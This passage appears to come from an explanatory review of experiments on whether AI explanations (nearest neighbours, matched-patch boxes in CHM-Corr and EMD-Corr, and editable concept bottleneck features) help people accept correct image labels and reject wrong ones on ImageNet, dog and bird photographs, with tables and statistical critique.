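On ImageNet, this group had the highest accuracy and did significantly better than the groups with Grad-CAM and the classifier-blind map (p < 0.035), though the researchers report no significant advantage over people who saw only the label and score. On dogs, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy. The rates for unaltered photographs show how the two results differ:

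| Shown with the label and score | Pictures | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | ImageNet | 85.62% | 39.20% |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet | 89.28% | 36.67% |
| Nothing more | dogs | 75.14% | 58.29% |
| Nearest neighbours | dogs | 79.56% | 66.99% |

Nearest neighbours were the only explanation with which people accepted more correct labels and fewer wrong ones on ImageNet, although the 2.5-point drop in wrong acceptances could easily be due to chance. On dogs, people shown nearest neighbours accepted more correct labels but also more wrong ones, as did people shown Extremal Perturbation maps. People responded to the two displays in nearly the same way on both unaltered and adversarial dogs, even though the displays look very different.

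Nearest neighbours nevertheless gave the highest estimated accuracy for the natural mix of dog photographs, 82.88%, compared with 76.45% for no explanation. Most labels in that mix are right and have high confidence scores. Neighbours helped most with these labels, which least need checking. People accepted 97% of them with neighbours and 87% without, which alone adds nearly eight points to the weighted score. People shown neighbours rejected fewer wrong labels at every level of difficulty, but wrong labels are too rare in the mix for this to lower the score much.

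### Why a similar breed looks like confirmation

When the AI mislabelled a dog, the neighbours often showed a breed very similar to the true one, and how the method picks examples makes this problem worse.

Suppose the network labels a Bernese mountain dog "Gordon setter". ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per category, and the method picks the three Gordon setters that the network rates most similar to this dog. These will tend to have the same pose, markings and lighting. A random Gordon setter might look noticeably slimmer or have less white on its chest, but the search favours photographs in which such differences are hardest to see. A person who compares the pictures finds a good match and reasonably takes it as support for the wrong label.

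Everyone had already seen three photographs of the named breed. The nearest neighbours added only three more, chosen for their resemblance to the dog being classified, and none of the six showed a Bernese mountain dog.

The same search can expose an error when the categories are far apart. Even the lorikeet that best matches a bee eater has a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks. The neighbours also helped people accept some right labels that the network was unsure of. In one photograph, the African hunting dogs were partly hidden, and the neighbours showed people clearly what the species looks like.

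### Eleven machine learning researchers

Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine learning researchers. The six who were shown nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who were shown Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. In their introduction, they describe neighbours as "significantly more useful" to experts.

The evidence for that is weak. Individual scores varied much more in the Grad-CAM group than in the nearest-neighbour group, with standard deviations of 8.69 and 2.98 points. A t-test that allows for this unequal variation gives a p-value of about 0.09 on the published figures. The researchers also say they recruited people who knew feature attribution well for the Grad-CAM group and people who knew nearest-neighbour algorithms well for the other, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

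The experts judged ImageNet photographs, not dogs, and were experts in the methods rather than in the categories. No expert group worked without an explanation. With neighbours, they scored 76.67%, almost the same as the laypeople's 76.08%. This suggests that knowing how the examples are chosen adds little, though six people are weak evidence.

### Classifiers that match patches

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows a whole animal, so people have to work out which part of it matters. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes classifiers that compare small patches of photographs and then show people the patches they matched. Two of the three researchers had also run the dog experiment.

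One of the classifiers, CHM-Corr, labels a bird in six steps:

1. **Retrieve candidates.** A ResNet-50 network turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, and the classifier finds the 50 most similar of CUB's 5,994 training photographs.
2. **Match patches.** It divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. For each of the 49 patches, a separate network finds the corresponding patch in a candidate photograph, ideally beak to beak and wing to wing.
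3. **Drop unimportant patches.** It keeps the patches that most resemble the candidate photograph as a whole, which should remove much of the background.
4. **Re-rank.** It scores each candidate by its five most similar pairs of patches and sorts the 50 candidates again.
5. **Vote.** The most common species among the top 20 becomes the label. If 12 of the 20 are Western gulls, the label is "Western gull" with a confidence score of 60%.
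6. **Show the evidence.** People see up to five of the closest photographs of the predicted species, with boxes around the matched patches.

The other classifier, EMD-Corr, compares every patch with every other patch before it decides which ones correspond. It treats each photograph as a set of weights spread over 49 patches and looks for the cheapest way to move the weights of one photograph onto the other:

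$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,f_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the difference between patch $i$ of the test photograph and patch $j$ of the candidate, and $f_{ij}$ is the weight that moves between them. Most of the weight moves between similar patches because their $d_{ij}$ is small. EMD-Corr calculates the distance between the photographs by adding up $d_{ij}f_{ij}$ over the five pairs with the largest $f_{ij}$.

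A plain nearest-neighbour classifier does not use patches and labels an image by a direct vote among the 20 most similar photographs. In all three cases the examples help determine the label, whereas in the dog experiment ResNet-34 chose the label before the researchers looked for neighbours. If people accept wrong labels because explanations are unfaithful to the classifier, these displays should make them do so less often.

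### Fewer wrong acceptances, and fewer right ones

The bird experiment had 355 laypeople, about 60 in each of six groups. Each person judged 30 labels, half of which were correct on average, after seeing six photographs of the named species. One group saw only ResNet-50's label and confidence score. Two groups saw the patch-matching classifiers' examples without the boxes, to test whether the boxes mattered.

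The table gives the results on birds. Nguyen and colleagues published the accuracy and some of the acceptance rates. The other acceptance rates follow from each group's accuracy and its overall share of accepted labels. The last column gives the sensitivity $d'$, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the label and score | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | $d'$ |
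|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (ResNet-50) | 65.5% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.8% | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 |
| CHM-Corr examples, no boxes | 65.7% | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr examples with boxes | 69.7% | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 |
| EMD-Corr examples, no boxes | 64.1% | 92.9% | 64.6% | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr examples with boxes | 67.6% | 84.9% | 49.7% | 1.04 |

Showing people plain neighbours again made them accept more wrong labels, by eight points. This time the classifier had chosen the label by a vote among those neighbours, so a faithful explanation evidently doesn't prevent people from agreeing with wrong labels.

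The boxes seem to be much better at preventing wrong agreement. Both groups that saw them were significantly more accurate than every other group, and with CHM-Corr people accepted fewer than half of the wrong labels. In one case, both the plain classifier and CHM-Corr labelled a phoebe "olive-sided flycatcher". All four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

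But people with boxes also rejected more of the right labels. For CHM-Corr, $d'$ is 1.17 with or without boxes, and for EMD-Corr it is slightly lower with them. On these figures, the boxes made people more willing to reject labels without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. This raised accuracy because half the labels were wrong and most people had been agreeing too readily.

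Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra rejections. The re-ranked photographs were more varied, which gave people more chances to notice a difference. The boxes also sometimes fell on background or other uninformative patches, which may have lowered people's confidence in the AI. The second explanation fits the unchanged $d'$ better, because uninformative boxes can accompany a right label as easily as a wrong one. The groups without boxes also saw re-ranked photographs, but they still accepted more wrong labels than people who saw no examples.

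At the rates in the table, the boxes would improve people's accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 69% of the time. CHM-Corr labels 83.3% of CUB's test photographs correctly, so people would score about 84% without the boxes and 81% with them. For every 100 photographs, the boxes would help people catch two or three more errors but make them reject five or six more right labels. That could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong label does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with mushrooms, but hardly for naming birds.

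Some species look so alike that nearly everyone accepted the wrong label. People with CHM-Corr's boxes accepted "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike 20 times and "Western gull" for a California gull 15 times. When each part of the true species resembles the same part of the wrong one, matching parts such as wings is no better a test than matching whole birds.

On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. People who saw only ResNet-50's label and score did best, with 81.56%, and those who saw plain neighbours did worst, with 75.76%. Neighbours had helped in the earlier ImageNet experiment, but there every group judged the same classifier's labels on the same 450 photographs. In the later experiment, each classifier had its own photographs and errors, so ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The same problem affects the comparison between ResNet-50 and the other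 classifiers on birds, so the comparisons with and without boxes are more reliable.

### What the team figures measure

Nguyen and colleagues report that people and AI together did better than either alone on both ImageNet and CUB. The figures for people alone, such as 65.5% on birds, come from the group that saw ResNet-50's label and score, so these people were not really working alone. The best-known team figure, 87.94% on ImageNet, is an average over the four classifiers, which scored 85.83% on their own.

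For birds, human-AI teams averaged 86.80% accuracy and the AI alone averaged 86.78%. The effect of adding people ranged from a loss of 0.74 points with the plain neighbours classifier to a gain of 0.77 points with CHM-Corr.

Nguyen and colleagues did not have people and AI judge each photograph together to get these figures. The AI's label stands if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and people judge only the rest. With ResNet-50 on birds, the threshold was 55%, which 92.16% of the photographs reached. The AI was right on 89.85% of those, and people made the correct decision on 59.27% of the others:

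$$0.9216 \times 89.85\% + 0.0784 \times 59.27\% = 87.45\%$$

The team's high score on birds comes mostly from photographs that no person judged. According to the same table, about 61% of the labels below the threshold were wrong, and rejecting all of them would have done slightly better than the people did.

That comparison is a little unfair to people, because their 59.27% comes from the experiment, where wrong labels were far more common than in the full collection. Roughly nine in ten of the low-scoring labels they judged were wrong. If people are better at accepting right labels than at rejecting wrong ones, they would do somewhat better on the full collection. But they would judge only 8% of the photographs, so the total could not change much.

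The team gains on ImageNet were larger, between 1.3 and 2.5 points. People are useful for checking the labels the AI is least sure of when they know what the objects look like. The same difference between familiar and unfamiliar categories appeared in the 2021 experiments.

### Letting people choose the patches

Letting people choose which parts of a bird CHM-Corr compares could avoid matches on the background, but it did not significantly improve accuracy in a 2024 follow-up experiment on bird photographs. People who could do this and watch the label and examples change averaged 73.57%, while those with the fixed display averaged 72.68% (p = 0.749). About half of the labels were right, and people struggled to reject the wrong ones.

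The published test implies a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference, so the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of five points, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The examples suggest why the control did not help more. When the classifier had wrongly labelled a lazuli bunting "indigo bunting", pointing to other parts of the bird changed the label to "lazuli bunting", which encouraged people to reject the first answer. But such a change could also make them doubt a right answer. For one rufous hummingbird, a person's choice of patches changed the correct label to "Anna's hummingbird". A changed label is a sign that the classifier scores two species similarly, which can happen whether its first answer was right or wrong.

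Sometimes no choice of patches leads to the true species. CHM-Corr only re-ranks the 50 candidates from its first search, so the right species cannot win the vote if few or none of them show it. The label for one chipping sparrow changed from Baird's sparrow to clay-coloured, vesper and Savannah sparrow, but never to the correct species.

### Examples from several likely categories

None of these displays showed people the second most likely label. Suppose a plain nearest-neighbour classifier finds 11 Western gulls and nine California gulls among its 20 nearest neighbours. The label is "Western gull" at 55%, and the screen shows five Western gulls and no California gulls, even though the classifier has already found nine.

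If people saw examples from several probable categories, they could judge which gull a bird most resembles, instead of only whether it looks like a Western gull. A layperson can make this comparison without knowing the species, because differences between the sets of pictures, such as the shade of grey on the back or the colour of the legs, show what to check. This should reduce acceptance of wrong labels most when the true species is among the options and visibly differs from the others. It cannot help if the true species is missing, and it may make people doubt correct labels by showing them a plausible alternative.

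Some of the earlier evidence supports that worry. When Folke and colleagues showed people examples from both the network's category and a rival one, people predicted somewhat more of the network's errors but fewer of its right answers. Predicting a label is a different task from judging one, so the gains and losses might differ for gulls. Still, the experiment with the boxes shows that it is a mistake to count only the wrong labels that a contrast helps people reject.

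The gain from contrast may also depend on people knowing what to compare. Two rows of gull photographs differ in many ways that have nothing to do with species, such as age, posture and light. With a list of the features that separate the two species, people would know which differences to look for.

### Features that people can check and change

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested such a list on two sparrows from CUB. A concept bottleneck model first decides which of a set of named features a picture shows, then calculates the label from those features alone.

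Their model used six features. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides pointed to Le Conte's sparrow, and a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest pointed to the Savannah sparrow. The model gave each feature a value $c_k$ between −1 (absent) and +1 (present) and combined them with fixed weights $w_k$:

$$P(\text{Savannah}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k c_k}}$$

Suppose the sum is −0.4, so the model gives the Savannah sparrow a 40% chance and answers "Le Conte's". It failed to detect the stripes on the chest and set that feature to −0.5. A person who sees the stripes clicks the box, and the value becomes +1. If the weight is 1, the sum rises by 1.5 to 1.1, the chance of a Savannah sparrow rises to 75%, and the label changes. A layperson who has never heard of either bird can see whether a chest has stripes and correct the model, which no heatmap allows.

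The participants were native English speakers from the UK, recruited through Prolific. They studied three photographs of each of the two species, then classified ten birds without feedback. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible. The model classified eight of the ten birds correctly, close to its 81.4% accuracy on the test set. Participants who had its help read a warning that it could make mistakes.

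After exclusions, 342 people remained, in four groups of 85 or 86. One group had no help, one saw only the model's label, one also saw which features the model had detected, and one could change those features as well. No group saw heatmaps.

| Help from the model | Accuracy, all birds | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
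| Label and features | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and features that people could change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the other two columns, given that eight of every ten birds had correct labels. Rounding could make each figure off by up to 4.5 points. There were only two species to choose from, so anyone who was wrong when the model was wrong had given the same answer as the model.

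Both groups that saw features did significantly better overall than people with no help (p = 0.016 and 0.005), while people who saw only the label did not. But neither features group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the features may have added little.

As the last column shows, people without any help named the wrong species about 31% of the time on the birds the model got wrong. When they saw the model's label, they did so about 45% of the time. Much of the wrong agreement therefore came from the label alone. Adding the features did not reduce it. The five-point difference between the second and third rows may be just rounding, since the researchers' statistical model shows almost no difference between the two groups on these birds.

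When people could change the features, wrong agreement fell to 40% and agreement with right labels barely dropped, which is what better judgment would produce. But even these people seem to have done worse on the model's errors than people with no help. No difference between groups on wrong labels was significant after correction for 12 comparisons, although the one between no help and fixed features came close (p = 0.058). Each person saw only two wrong labels, drawn from four photographs, so the results could be quite different with other birds.

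### People who used the boxes

People changed 33% of the features that the model had detected wrongly, but only 5% of those it had detected correctly. When they changed at least one feature, they named the bird correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they changed none.

In this group, 30 of 86 people never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). Accuracy on birds the model got wrong rises from 60% to 65%. Bogani and colleagues rely on this comparison to conclude that interactive features can improve on a plain label.

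That conclusion is weaker than one drawn from randomly assigned groups, because people who clicked were probably trying harder. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that removing the non-clickers made no such difference in a second experiment with emails. This is weak support, since effort may matter more for birds than for emails. Better support is that the clickers were more accurate on birds where they changed a feature than on birds where they did not, although they chose which birds to spend time on.

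The exclusions are another reason for caution. Bogani and colleagues removed 196 people for failing an attention check, 130 of them from the group with no help, which kept fewer than 40% of its original members. If the people who remained were unusually attentive, the comparison overstates how well people do without help. The main results did not change when the researchers used only the first 400 participants, whom they had assigned entirely at random, but this does not correct for the uneven exclusions.

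The researchers also renamed some features to make them easier to understand, but two of the new names describe something else. People saw "crested head" for a feature that CUB calls "brown crown", and "warm-coloured eyebrow" for a colour on the back of the neck. The detectors had learned from the original annotations, so a person who looked for a crest and found none could have switched off a feature that the model had detected correctly. An experiment with matching names might show a larger benefit.

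Wrongly detected features may also have led people to reject some correct labels. Among people who could see the features but not change them, each detection error was associated with lower odds of following a correct label (odds ratio 0.72), but there was no such drop among people who could change them. The difference between the two groups was just significant (p = 0.042), in an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory.

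In the email experiment, 363 people sorted messages as legitimate or fraudulent with help from a model of the same kind. Showing people features that they could not change reduced wrong agreement. When the model was wrong, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Most people have read plenty of emails and could judge for themselves whether a message that "requests a reply" sounded genuine. This fits the idea that features help people catch errors when they already know something about the categories, but emails and birds differ in too many other ways to be sure.

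### Right and wrong labels side by side

The table compares people who saw each explanation with people who saw only the AI's label or the label and its confidence score. All the photographs were unaltered. For the sparrows, accepting a label means naming the species the model predicted.

Most of the explanations made people accept more correct labels and more wrong ones, so this tendency is not unique to saliency maps. Boxes around matched patches made people accept fewer of both. In only two rows, neighbours for ImageNet and features that people could change, did people accept more correct labels and fewer wrong ones, and both times the drop in wrong acceptances could be due to chance. The rows for CUB birds are rougher than the rest because they compare different classifiers on different photographs.

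| Explanation | Pictures | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | dogs | 75% → 78% | 58% → 61% |
| Extremal Perturbation | dogs | 75% → 79% | 58% → 68% |
| Nearest neighbours | dogs | 75% → 80% | 58% → 67% |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet | 86% → 89% | 39% → 37% |
| Nearest neighbours that voted for the label | CUB birds | 90% → 96% | 59% → 67% |
| Matched patches, CHM-Corr | CUB birds | 90% → 86% | 59% → 47% |
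| Matched patches, EMD-Corr | CUB birds | 90% → 85% | 59% → 50% |
| Named features | two sparrows | 85% → 90% | about 45% → about 50% |
| Named features that people could change | two sparrows | 85% → 89% | about 45% → 40% |
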